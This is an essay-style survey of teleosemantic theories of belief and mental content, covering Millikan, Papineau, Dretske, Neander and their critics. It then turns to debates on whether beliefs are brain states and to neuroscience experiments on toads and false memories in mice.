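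Millikan offers this as a hypothesis about biology, not as an analysis of the word "intention". It fits the common assumption that people can't sincerely intend to do something without believing they will do it. This assumption is open to doubt, since many people seem to intend to give up smoking while expecting to fail. Perhaps their intentions describe a future they don't quite believe in, or perhaps a state can settle what to do without describing anything.

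Artiga raises a broader objection in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Many teleosemanticists hold that simple signals are both descriptive and directive. He argues that this view, combined with the core of their theory, implies that every representation is both, which would leave no purely descriptive beliefs. This seems to follow because any consumer that uses a signal needs some condition to hold and has some result to produce. Millikan can answer that the belief about the umbrella isn't supposed to produce any particular result, since it leads to action only after it combines with a desire through practical reasoning. If this is right, the difference between beliefs and intentions depends on how an animal's inner states work together, and an animal whose signals lead straight to action won't have purely descriptive or purely directive states.

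### Wishes for good weather and plans nobody has had before

People want many things that their desires can't bring about. Critics cite the desire for sunny weather and the desire to change the past, and Millikan herself mentions the desire to square the circle, which nobody could satisfy. The desire to commit suicide presents a different problem, because acting on it has never helped anyone survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. His desire is so new that it has no history of selection.

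Millikan's defence is partly that things often fail to perform their functions, which accounts for desires that are merely hard to satisfy. For the rest, Kingsbury appeals to the mapping rule. Under the historically selected rule, desires guide people to produce the states of affairs that the desires map onto. This rule also covers desires that have never helped to satisfy themselves, just as the rule for bee dances covers places that no bee has yet indicated. The desire for sun tomorrow is systematically related to desires that do sometimes help to satisfy themselves, such as the desire for a fire this evening, and it gets its content from its place among them.

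Papineau could similarly say that once basic beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can combine those concepts in new ways. The encyclopedia notes that he would have to spell this out in detail. This reply also changes the original claim that a desire is for whatever it has the function of producing. On this account, a desire for sunshine gets its content from a system of desires that usually concern things people can affect, and it is far from obvious that this desire has the function of producing sunshine.

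This objection is weaker against intentions, because people generally intend only what they think they can do something about. Joan may want a sunny day, but she can only intend to hold her party on one. New plans are common, though. If John forms the intention to bury his phone, that intention can derive a function from the systems that form and carry out plans, just as a new belief can derive one from the systems that form beliefs. The mapping rule then determines that the plan is about a phone and a magnolia. Harmful plans can get their content in the same way, since a system for carrying out intentions may have evolved because enough of them were useful, even if some were not.

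### Food in the fridge

Papineau begins with desires and derives the content of beliefs from them. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is for the effect that led natural selection or learning to favour it. A belief's truth condition is then, roughly, the condition which guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires that motivate them.

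Suppose Joan wants food, and some state in her head combines with this desire to send her to the fridge. That state is the belief that there is food in the fridge, because if there is food there, going to the fridge will get her what she wants.

But Joan also relies on other beliefs, such as where the fridge is and where she is standing, so Papineau applies his formula to whole sets of beliefs. We can then compare different sets that contain the same belief to see what it contributes to each. For example, the belief about food in the fridge might also lead Joan to invite a friend to lunch or skip a trip to the shop, and these actions depend on different further beliefs.

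The word "guarantees" causes more trouble. Joan's beliefs could all be true and the fridge door could still be stuck, and she probably has no beliefs about the strength of gravity or the amount of oxygen in the kitchen. Millikan avoids this difficulty because her Normal conditions need not guarantee anything, but she then has to say which of the many conditions behind past successes belong to the content.

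It is also unclear which of a desire's effects fixes what the desire is about. The desire for food leads to eating, then to the absorption of nutrients, and eventually perhaps to children. Papineau answers with Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have within a larger system. The heart's specific function is pumping blood. Hearts also help to circulate oxygen, but if the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood, the heart isn't malfunctioning. Likewise, Joan's thirst has done its own job once there is water in her body, even if her stomach then malfunctions.

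Kingsbury has a harder example, the desire for something sweet. In the past, sweet things contained sugar, and the sugar gave people energy. The sweet taste itself looks like a by-product as far as reproduction is concerned, yet a sugar-free sweet satisfies the desire. Kingsbury suggests that we look at the systems that use the desire as a representation. The systems for reasoning and action do this when they combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where the nearest chocolate is, whereas the digestive system benefits from the sugar without using the desire in this way. This seems the right place to look, but the beliefs about what is sweet need content too, and a complete theory would have to explain that content without assuming that the desire is for sweetness.

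### A bacterium and a bar magnet

Dretske instead explains content through what a state has the function of indicating. On his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one.

His best-known example is a marine bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. It contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull it towards magnetic north. In its natural habitat this takes it down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may instead swim upwards to its death. Whether this is a case of misrepresentation depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they misrepresent where it is. If it is to indicate the direction of the local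 magnetic field, they are accurate, and the bacterium goes the wrong way because someone has changed the field.

Selection doesn't seem to favour either answer, because the magnets indicated the sediment only *by* indicating the field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, where "distal" means far along the chain of causes. The problem also arises in ordinary perception. When Joan sees a chair across the room, light from it forms a pattern on her retinas. Her visual state should turn out to be about the chair rather than the pattern, since the chair is what she would try to sit on.

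Even if the bacterium had a second way to detect the sediment, such as sensitivity to light, its inner state might still be about "magnetic north or dim light" rather than the sediment. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing has states with definite content. There would then be no fixed list of nearby causes for the state to be about. However, this seems to deny definite content to innate perceptual systems, and some philosophers doubt that it solves the problem even for animals that learn. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

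Neither problem arises in the same form for Millikan. The bacterium's ancestors benefited from reaching water with little oxygen, and a magnetic field would have been no use to them without such water. On her theory, then, the bar magnet produces a misrepresentation. Her theory also doesn't require that a signal ever guaranteed what it represents. In the invented beaver example, the probability of danger given a splash is only 0.1, so on Dretske's definition the splashes wouldn't indicate danger unless the background conditions excluded the falling branches.

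Neander keeps Dretske's emphasis on causes but replaces indication with what she calls response functions. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state, then the system has the function of responding to red things in that way, and the state means that something red is present.

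To explain why a visual state is not about nearby causes such as light, she points out that one response can be a means to another. The visual system responds to the light reflected from a red thing, and selection favoured this because it was a way of responding to the red thing, not the other way round. This asymmetry gives the right result, that the state is about the red thing rather than the light. Critics have questioned whether the extra condition is consistent with her basic idea, and Peter Schulte has argued that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

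### What does a frog's signal mean?

A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Suppose it snaps at a drifting speck of dirt. Its visual system has sent a signal to the mechanism that controls its tongue, and whether that signal was false depends on what it meant.

| Theory | What determines the content | What the frog's signal means | Is the signal false when the thing is dirt? |
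|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that explains how the consumer fed past frogs | Frog food is present | Yes |
| Papineau | The condition that ensures success in the specific task of catching prey | A flying insect is present | Yes |
| Dretske (1986) | What the signal has the function of indicating | Not settled, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect the same thing | Not settled |
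| Neander | What the visual system has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving is present | No |

On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt has seen correctly, even though it gets no food. Her theory still allows for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, which will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Their signals are false because a hand is not small.

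Fodor used the frog to argue that functions cannot settle content. Suppose that in some pond all the flies are small, dark, moving things, and nothing else is. If snapping at flies helped the frogs, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and nothing in its history would seem to make one description correct rather than the other.

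A related difficulty remains even if the pond also contains some drifting dirt. Neander illustrates it with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen. They could then move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all these effects, just as it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small, dark, moving things, for helping the frog catch them and for getting it fed.

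Papineau once concluded that the frog's signal had no definite content, but he now thinks that specific functions settle what it is about. Frogs don't seem to have desires that their various systems share, so he applies the idea directly to the prey-catching system. If a frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, Papineau says, the fault isn't in that system. One can explain how the larger system for filling the stomach works by saying that one part catches prey and another swallows it, without mentioning the signal. The signal is needed only to explain how the frog catches prey, so it concerns insects and not stomach-filling.

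Fodor's objection therefore fails against the most developed theories, since Millikan's, Papineau's and Neander's each give a definite answer, though the answers differ. A detector's function may seem indeterminate until we decide whether what matters is the success of the signal's user or the sensitivity of its maker, and we can't decide that from the frog's history alone. Neander appeals to the sciences of the mind. According to mainstream theories of vision, the visual system represents the surface features of things before their deeper properties, which suits "small, dark and moving" much better than "food". Millikan's answer has the advantage of explaining why the signal was worth having, because a frog doesn't benefit from smallness or darkness as such.

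Some philosophers have looked for a compromise. Nicholas Agar includes everything that mattered to selection in the content of the frog's signal, so that it means "small, dark, moving frog food". Karl Bergman accepts that the signal is somewhat indeterminate, which he compares to ordinary vagueness, but sees no reason to expect the same indeterminacy in human beliefs. That seems plausible, because Joan can use her beliefs in ways that distinguish these contents. She can think that something is a fly without taking it for food, and she can recognise a small, dark, moving thing as a speck of dirt. The frog uses its signal only to trigger snapping, which it would do whichever of these contents the signal had.

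### Infected flies and the kimu

Even if the frog's signal is about food, Millikan has to explain why it isn't also about the other conditions that had to hold for food to help the frog. A meal wouldn't have helped a frog without oxygen, for example, so the signal might also mean that there is enough oxygen in the air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and there is just as much oxygen when the frog sees nothing. This reply works less well for other conditions, such as the fly being uninfected and no crow waiting nearby to eat the frog. Catching a fly helped past frogs only when these conditions held too. Neander argued that, on Millikan's theory, the signal should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about".

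Millikan replies that the frog's visual system doesn't have the function of producing signals that match anything so specific. It would have that function only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing available to it does. The restriction is sensible, but it gives the producer a larger role in fixing content than her earlier statements of the theory suggested. It also brings her closer to Neander, who starts with what the producer can detect.

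Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show that theories based on use give implausible contents. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that time, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them.

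On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf, because the absence of snorf explains how B helped. Pietroski finds that incredible, since a kimu surely just wants to see something red. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. A modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds incredible. She asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, given that nobody can see nutritional value. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But liking red may be reason enough, since many people climb hills for the view.

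Papineau's more useful reply is that the story is underdescribed. If B does nothing except send the kimu uphill, and its only benefit has been to keep them away from snorf, it is less strange to treat it as a simple predator-avoidance signal. But if the kimu can also use B to find apples, avoid blood or satisfy a wish to see red things, the condition that makes all these uses succeed may well be the presence of red. Pietroski's description of what the kimu enjoy and desire suggests the second kind of creature. Neander doesn't need to know which kind they are, because on her view B means red in both cases.

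### Quarks, democracy and tomorrow

Neander's theory gives simple answers for perception partly because she confines it to perception. People can also think about tomorrow, even though tomorrow doesn't cause those thoughts. This is no objection to Neander, since her theory covers only perception, but we still need an explanation of how to get from states that mean "red" to thoughts about next week.

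Christopher Peacocke and others suspect that teleosemantics has special difficulty explaining thoughts about some kinds of things. Future and non-existent things, unlike food, mates and predators, cannot have affected who survived. Quarks pose the opposite problem. They were always present, whether or not a thought about them helped, so a simple history of selection can't single them out as what the thought is about.

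As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no naturalistic theory has yet clearly explained how people think about democracy, virtue or even carburettors. Learning, copying or derived functions could give a concept of carburettors a function, but teleosemanticists still have to explain what makes that concept about carburettors.

Millikan has a partial explanation. She thinks people are born with mechanisms for learning to recognise things of various general sorts, such as faces or species of animal. When Joan meets a new neighbour, the mechanism for faces acquires the function of recognising him in particular, much as imprinting adapts a duckling to its own mother. Joan's concept then refers to him because its function is to recognise him. This holds whatever she believes about him, even if she is wrong about his name, job and age.

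This works best for things that people can meet again and identify as the same, such as a neighbour, a species or a kind of metal. It might just work for carburettors. It is harder to see how it would work for democracy, which people learn about largely through talk and argument, and about which they disagree even when they agree on all the visible facts. Quarks are harder still, since people can think about them only with the help of a theory. Papineau could perhaps build some of these concepts from simpler ones, but he would need to say which ones, and how they acquired their own content.

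## Is a belief the same thing as the brain state that does its job?

A theory can explain why Joan's belief is about the umbrella without settling what the belief is. Presumably some structure in her brain does the belief's job, much as a lump of muscle in her chest pumps her blood. Philosophers call that structure the belief's realiser. The claim that the belief is its realiser could mean several things, some much more plausible than others.

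### Types, instances and roles

On the boldest version, each *type* of belief is a type of brain state. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, illustrates this sort of identity with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists explain the rule by identifying baking soda with a particular compound, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas with carbon dioxide. If the belief that it is raining were a type of brain state in the same way, everyone who had the belief would be in the same neural state, and a creature without neurons couldn't have it.

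A more modest claim is that each *particular* belief is some particular physical state. Joan's belief that it is raining might be one kind of neural structure and Susan's another, just as every clock is a physical object even though clocks are made of different materials. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that psychology relates to physics in this way.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because it plays a certain causal role. Structures of different kinds can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Functionalism doesn't imply that beliefs are physical, since a ghostly state might play the role if there were ghosts.

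Millikan suggests that a function is multiply realised when the mechanisms that perform it work on different principles, not when they embody the same principle in different materials. She doubts, for example, that liver function is multiply realised just because some people's livers have more cells than others'. By this standard, it isn't obvious that human beliefs have many kinds of realiser. Fodor offered this as a possibility, without evidence. Millikan asks why brains should vary more than digestive systems, since people don't all digest their food with different enzymes. The best reason she can find is that people learn to do the same things in different ways. They multiply in their heads by different methods, for example, and Helen Keller must have recognised things by properties that most people ignore.

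Yet Millikan doesn't think that human beliefs match up one by one with types of brain state either. If anything in the brain corresponds to the meanings of thoughts, she expects logical relations among thoughts to correspond to causal relations among brain states. She compares this to dentistry, where a dentist cares about how well someone's lower jaw fits the teeth and the upper jaw, not particularly about its exact shape. Similarly, the structure that realises Joan's belief might be a belief about rain only because of how it fits with the rest of her brain and with the weather.

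### The madman and the Martian

David Lewis tested both the identity theory and functionalism with two imaginary cases of pain. A madman feels pain, but exercise causes it, it helps him concentrate, and he has no wish to be rid of it. A Martian reacts to injury just as we do, but his mind is hydraulic, and his pain consists of cavities inflating in his feet. Lewis thought both could be in pain. On the identity theory, pain is the neural state that humans are in when they are hurt, so the madman can have it but the Martian can't. Functionalism defines pain as whatever state plays the usual role, which includes the Martian's state but excludes the madman's.

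According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis showed how to reconcile the motives behind the two theories. Closer to Truth's *Lewis's analytic functionalism and causal role identity theory* explains that he used pain's role to pick out the state that occupies it, and identified pain with that state. On this view, called realiser functionalism, human pain is one physical state and Martian pain is another. Role functionalists instead identify pain with the property of having a state that plays the role, which humans and Martians share. The state is like the person who is mayor, who differs from town to town, while the property is like being mayor, which all those people have in common.

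To include the madman, Lewis said that a state is pain if it *typically* plays the role of pain in the right population. In *David Lewis, anesthesia by genocide* (2011), Eric Schwitzgebel discusses how to choose that population. Lewis thought the population should preferably be our own, should include the individual in question, should be one in which he isn't exceptional, and should be a natural kind such as a species. The Martian's population isn't ours, and the madman is exceptional in his, but each case meets the other three conditions.

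Schwitzgebel points out a strange consequence of Lewis's theory. Suppose a state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in one man and a few others. The theory implies that the man is in pain when he is in that state. If someone then killed everyone except him and those few, the state would typically play the role of hunger, so his pain would cease without any change inside him.

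### A job instead of a typical role

Proper functions avoid this consequence, because killing people today cannot change what a state's ancestors did. They also explain differently what goes wrong in the madman. Suppose an injury cuts Joan's belief about the umbrella off from the systems that plan her actions, so that she walks past the closet every wet morning and gets soaked. The brain state no longer guides what she does. For Millikan it is still a belief, though a malfunctioning one, because the mechanism that made it was selected for making states that guide action.

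Lewis could agree about Joan, since her state still has its typical role in other people. But if an epidemic injured nearly everyone in this way, the state's typical role would change while its function stayed the same, at least until selection had time to act. Millikan's answer seems better here, because it would be odd if a disease could stop a state from being a belief merely by becoming common.

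A structure can also behave like a belief without being one. Imagine that a scar in Joan's brain happens to make her reach for the umbrella whenever it rains. The scar has some of the effects of a belief, but no mechanism produced it while doing its own job, so it has no function and isn't about rain. Millikan applies the same reasoning to whole people. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she repeats a claim from her 1984 book that an exact physical double of a person, formed by accident, would have no beliefs or intentions.

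Many people find that very hard to accept, and the scar is the easier case, partly because it does so little. But both follow from the principle that objects with identical structures can have different functions, as Chemero's review of *White Queen Psychology and Other Essays for Alice* summarises it. The review also quotes Millikan's comparison between the mind and money. Someone with a dime in her pocket isn't carrying the whole American currency system, and similarly, much of what makes a state a belief lies outside the head. Anyone who thinks that Joan's mental states must depend only on what is happening inside her now will therefore object to Millikan and Lewis for much the same reason.

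### Psychology without laws

Millikan argues in *Explanation in Biopsychology* that psychology doesn't need laws about what believers typically do, as the title of her 1986 paper "Thoughts Without Laws" suggests. It would seem to need such laws if beliefs were states with certain typical effects. Her argument compares psychology with biology, which mostly explains how hearts, eyes and mating displays work when they do work. Bigger fish eat most little fish, but a biologist who wants to understand little fish studies how they escape. Similarly, psychologists can study how beliefs lead to successful action without finding that they usually do. Rationality might even be something humans are supposed to achieve but seldom do.

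Millikan also doubts that psychologists would find laws if they looked for them. Newborns differ in temperament and ability, and chance probably affects which of several solutions to a problem occurs to someone. She sees no more reason to expect laws about exactly how an individual thinks than laws about how he plays tennis or reacts to allergens.

One objection is that we predict one another's behaviour all the time. Millikan replies that we rely mostly on habit and custom to do so. We know how people behave at the grocer's and that our friends usually do what they have said they will do. She points out that when friends lose each other in a crowd at a fair, each may try in vain to guess where the other will go.

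This probably underrates how much we rely on knowing what people believe. If Joan's friends learn that she thinks the last bus leaves at ten, they will expect her to get up from the table before then, even if they have never seen her catch a bus. But the argument allows some of these predictions to succeed. It requires only that a state can be a belief without obeying any law about what it will cause. Joan's belief about the bus is still a belief if she falls asleep on the sofa instead of leaving.

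### Would a Martian have our psychology?

Because functions don't depend on materials, Martians could have beliefs if their inner states had the right functions and the right sort of history. But human psychology wouldn't necessarily apply to them. Millikan (2021) argues that human psychology, Martian psychology and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences, assuming nobody had copied the robots' design from humans or Martians.

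Millikan's argument concerns what makes it reasonable to generalise from a few examples. A chemist can learn the boiling point of ether from one pure sample because all samples share the same inner nature. Members of a species instead resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors and live in a shared environment. Millikan calls such groups historical kinds. Another example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, a car whose fenders tended to rust before the rest of its body. An owner could learn this from other people's Valiants because they were all built from the same plan.

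Humans and Martians have no such connection. Some statements would be true of all believers by definition, but finding out how quickly humans forget names would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians. The philosophers David Papineau and Macdonald suggested that selection explains how different mechanisms come to do the same thing. Millikan agrees that it can. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters, for example, swim with very similar motions although they use different bones and muscles. But explaining this similarity by selection doesn't tell us what else these animals have in common.

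This makes the comparison between belief and water less exact. Millikan says that if two different substances resembled water for unrelated reasons, they wouldn't form a single scientific kind, and human and Martian beliefs seem to be such a pair. She can still call both beliefs, as biologists use "eye" for both a fly's compound eye and a human eye. But she may be too pessimistic about generalising. Any creature with limited memory has to lose some information or stop storing more, whatever its ancestry. It is harder to say whether such limits would produce many detailed similarities between human and Martian minds.

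### Do the neurons do all the work?

When Joan takes her umbrella, we naturally say she did so *because* she believed it was raining. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people commonly take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action. But if a state is a belief because of its history, it is hard to see how its being a belief could help produce anything. Joan's arm moves because nerve signals make her muscles contract, and a physiologist could trace those signals without mentioning her ancestors. A ticket machine likewise accepts a banknote because of its paper and ink. The note is genuine because of where it came from, but the machine would also accept a perfect forgery.

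Millikan concedes most of this. She says that having a certain history isn't a property with causal powers, and that a thing never performs its function directly because it has that function. If anything, it has the function because earlier things performed it.

She also denies that there must be a rough law connecting reasons with actions, other things being equal. Different believers need different conditions. Brain cells doing division need oxygen, while computer chips need an electric current, and a bat can catch a silent mosquito in the dark, which a human can't. The only law covering all of them would be that each would perform its function in the right circumstances. Such a law would be empty, because practically anything can be made to cause anything in the right circumstances.

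In her own account, reasons give what she calls, following Philip Pettit, normalizing explanations, which explain an event by its place in the proper working of some system or by a breakdown in it. For example, the dishes are clean because they have been through the dishwasher, or a car went through a red light because its brakes failed. One of her examples is close to a false belief. Someone puts soap into the tub of a washing machine instead of the dispenser, the suds rise and trip the switch that cuts off the water, and the machine starts washing with too little water. It would be natural to say that the machine thought it was full.

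Normalizing explanations can refer to physical causes without describing them. For example, people could explain brown hair by genes long before they knew what genes were made of. This is harder when the causes vary. If we know only that John opened a can with a can opener, we know little about the mechanism, because can openers work in many ways. Millikan answers that we still learn about a special kind of causal history. If a cat purrs because it has an organ for purring, then its ancestors' purrs are among the causes of its own.

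The answer is less satisfying for beliefs than for purrs. The first person to believe that something is a jaffa has no ancestors whose jaffa-beliefs could have helped cause hers, and Millikan admits that no such simple analysis applies when a function is derived. Millikan can still trace the belief to a mechanism with a long history. But that history explains why Joan has a mechanism for forming beliefs, and doesn't tell us what difference this belief made this morning, which is what we wanted to know.

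In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, which helps to separate these questions. Suppose the heating comes on one evening. The fall in temperature triggered it, but a fall in temperature turns on the heating rather than the lights because an electrician connected the thermostat to the boiler. The electrician's work is a structuring cause. Dretske argues that what a state indicates can be a structuring cause too. If a state in Joan's brain reliably indicated rain, and learning connected it to fetching an umbrella for that reason, then the fact that it indicated rain helps explain why it now sends her to the closet. Curry (2021) notes in *How Beliefs are like Colors* that Dretske distinguishes behaviour from bodily movement, and says that beliefs cause the behaviour while brain states cause the movement.

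History and the neurons then explain different things, just as the electrician and the cold evening do. This account works best for habits. If Joan reads a notice saying that the library is shut and turns round, learning has had no time to connect that particular belief to turning round. Dretske's idea may need something like Millikan's derived functions here. The structuring cause would then be whatever selected or trained the general mechanism that lets new beliefs combine with desires. That seems reasonable, but it means that the content of the new belief doesn't itself explain the wiring. The content explains the action only as one case of what the mechanism does with beliefs in general.

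### Is believing an inner state at all?

Lynne Rudder Baker thinks the whole problem comes from looking for beliefs among brain states. She opposes what she calls the Standard View. As Von Eckardt and Poland (2000) describe it in *In Defense of the Standard View*, if people have attitudes such as belief at all, each attitude is identical to, made up of, or realised by a particular brain state. Nearly everyone discussed so far holds this view, including Millikan, and so do philosophers who conclude that there are no beliefs because no brain states fit the description.

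In *Belief without reification*, a chapter on the view Baker calls Practical Realism, she maintains that believing something is an irreducible fact about a person. Facts about what Joan would do, say or think in various circumstances make it true that she has a belief. For example, if Joan hadn't believed it was raining, she would have left her umbrella at home. Baker argues that this is enough for the belief to explain why Joan took the umbrella, so we don't need to find a part of her brain that is the belief and then ask how its content moves her arm.

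Von Eckardt and Poland defend the Standard View against Baker. A natural reply to her is that something must make those facts about Joan true, and her brain is the obvious candidate. Baker could agree that Joan needs a brain without agreeing that any part of it is the belief. Joan couldn't be the fastest runner in her village without legs, but being the fastest runner isn't a state of her legs. On this view, whether a creature with a hydraulic mind has beliefs would depend on whether the right facts hold of it as a whole, and possibly on whether it is a person. We wouldn't need to find anything in its pipes that matched a human belief.

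Schwitzgebel identifies believing with having a pattern of dispositions. In *Industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019), he lists assumptions he finds in Fodor and in two more recent critics, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. One is that believing something normally requires a representation with that content somewhere in the mind. Another is that such a representation is normally either definitely present or definitely absent.

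Joan may be a counterexample to the second assumption. She says that the milk has run out, but she keeps going to the fridge for it and is surprised each time. On a dispositional view, she only partly fits the pattern for believing that there is milk, and there need be no hidden fact that settles whether she believes it. Millikan might say that Joan has two conflicting beliefs, or one that isn't doing its job. Millikan is also less committed to separate inner sentences than Fodor, since she describes beliefs as parts of an inner model of the environment, and a model can represent many things at once. But her view requires some inner states to have the job of representing, and Schwitzgebel's doesn't.

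Schwitzgebel would count a Martian with the right dispositions as a believer, however its hydraulics worked. These include dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. A creature that acted exactly like Joan when the milk ran out, but was never disposed to feel surprise, would have only some of them.

Curry thinks philosophers have been using one name for both the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life, which he calls attitudes, and the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. In his example, Delia orders a coffee from Mo, a barista, and warns her three-year-old son Roger that it is hot. All three believe there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo is thinking of a Guatemalan roast at a particular temperature, and Roger thinks any drinking vessel is a mug. In everyday life we ignore these differences and attribute the same belief to all three.

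Curry acknowledges that Millikan can explain this case, because the three inner states may share a job, but he disagrees with her about what attitudes are for. He argues that people who could work out what others believed knew whom to trust with food and children, and that people whose behaviour was easy to interpret were more likely to be trusted. He concludes that attitudes of belief evolved to make people intelligible to one another, as the colours of some fruits evolved for animals to see. Inner states that store information for an animal's own use are probably much older, and he accepts that Millikan's theory may apply to those.

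Curry's view implies that two observers who know all of someone's dispositions can attribute different beliefs to her and both be right. It also implies that there were no attitudes of belief before there was anyone to attribute them. But some beliefs are useful mainly because nobody else can detect them. If Joan has hidden her savings under a floorboard, her belief about where they are helps her most when no one suspects she has it. Curry might reply that secret beliefs depend on a general practice of being intelligible, but the most important thing this belief does seems to be guiding Joan back to the floorboard.

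On this account, a Martian could have attitudes of belief if its behaviour formed patterns that someone could recognise as taking the world to be a certain way. Only a study of its workings could show whether it also had the inner states. Curry thinks the same is true of humans. If scientists found nothing in the brain that resembled a belief, he would say that people still had beliefs in the everyday sense, but Millikan's claim that belief is a biological category like the heart would be very hard to defend.

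## Does the brain contain structures with these jobs?

If Millikan is right, something in Joan's head has the job of matching the whereabouts of her umbrella, and neuroscientists should in principle be able to find it. A good candidate would have to carry information about where the umbrella is, and some later system would have to use it because it carries that information. Finding brain cells that become active whenever she thinks of the umbrella wouldn't be enough, because something can carry information without being used for it. Her cheeks, for example, turn red in the cold and so carry information about the weather, but she doesn't use them to decide what to wear. Altering the candidate should also change her behaviour as a change of belief would, so if someone altered it to match an umbrella in the car, she should walk to the car.

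This kind of experiment can establish only a structure's causal role. Showing that the structure also has a proper function requires separate evidence about its history.

### A worm standing on end

A frog will leap at almost any small moving object, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve to find out what signals pass from the eye to the brain. They used magnets to slide small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye.

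They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming light. The fourth kind, which they called net convexity detectors, responds to small dark things with a curved boundary. When they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass through the area that one of these fibres covers, the fibre didn't respond. When they moved a fly-sized object over the picture, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the response disappeared.

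These fibres carry the sort of information an insect-eater needs. But the frogs weren't catching anything at the time, and nobody altered the fibres to see whether the frogs would hunt differently.

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes experiments on how common toads respond to moving shapes. A toad turns towards a black strip that moves lengthways, as a worm does. If the same strip moves crosswise, at right angles to its length, the toad doesn't treat it as prey. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, also respond differently to the two movements. Ewert's team recorded from these cells while toads moved about freely. When the strip moved lengthways, a cell's firing rose sharply, and the toad began to turn just after the peak. When it moved crosswise,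 the cell produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed motionless. Electrical stimulation of the layer containing these cells made toads perform prey-catching movements when no prey was present.

The team also destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells. Afterwards, both the cells and the toads no longer distinguished the two strips. This is close to altering a signal and getting the predicted change in behaviour. The test is imperfect because the damage removed an input to many tectal cells at once, and the electrical stimulation must have affected many cells too.

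Toads prefer the worm-like strip as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have any experience of catching prey, so natural selection is a more likely explanation for the preference than learning. Their mistakes fit this explanation. When the strip is black on a white background, a toad snaps at the leading end, but when it is white on black, the toad snaps at the trailing end and usually misses. This can happen even when every part of the toad is working normally, presumably because its ancestors seldom had to catch white worms on black ground.

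As far as these experiments show, though, the signal leads to hunting or to nothing, so it is much less versatile than a belief.

### A shock in the wrong box

Beliefs usually outlast whatever caused them, so stored information is a better place to look for them. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an "engram". In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) tried to change what an engram was about.

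The experimenters used mice in which recently active brain cells could produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevented this, so they could withdraw the drug for a while to label only the cells active during that time. A mouse first explored box A without the drug, which labelled cells in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The next day, back on the drug, it received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light from an implanted fibre reactivated the cells labelled in box A. The experimenters then returned it to box A, where it had never been shocked.

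Eight mice treated this way froze in box A, as frightened mice do, but not in an unfamiliar box C. Six control mice whose cells had no light-sensitive protein did not freeze more in box A. To check whether the first group was afraid of any box it had seen before, the experimenters let 11 new mice explore both A and C before the shocks, and reactivated only the cells from A. These mice also froze in A and not in C. Twelve mice without the protein and nine that received no light during the shocks didn't show the effect.

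In another group of mice, researchers labelled cells while the mice were in one of two connected chambers. After being shocked elsewhere with the light on, these mice spent more of their time in the other chamber. So the altered trace affected where the mice chose to go, as well as triggering freezing. Being useful for more than one kind of action is part of what distinguishes a belief from a toad's prey signal.

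"False memory" seems a fair description, because the mice behaved as though they had been shocked in box A when they hadn't. If the memory system's function is to store where bad things happen, the light made it store the wrong place. But the mice needn't have represented anything as elaborate as "I was shocked in box A yesterday". A learned link between the box and danger would explain the freezing and the avoidance, and nobody has shown that the mice could use that link in further reasoning.

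*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) reports a later extension of the method, in which experimenters labelled cells in 17-day-old mice and reactivated them during shocks at 63 days. Mice normally forget what they learn so young, yet these adults froze in the box they had explored as infants. Evidently a trace can survive when the animal can no longer use it in the ordinary way. On Millikan's account, a malfunctioning belief would be in much the same position.

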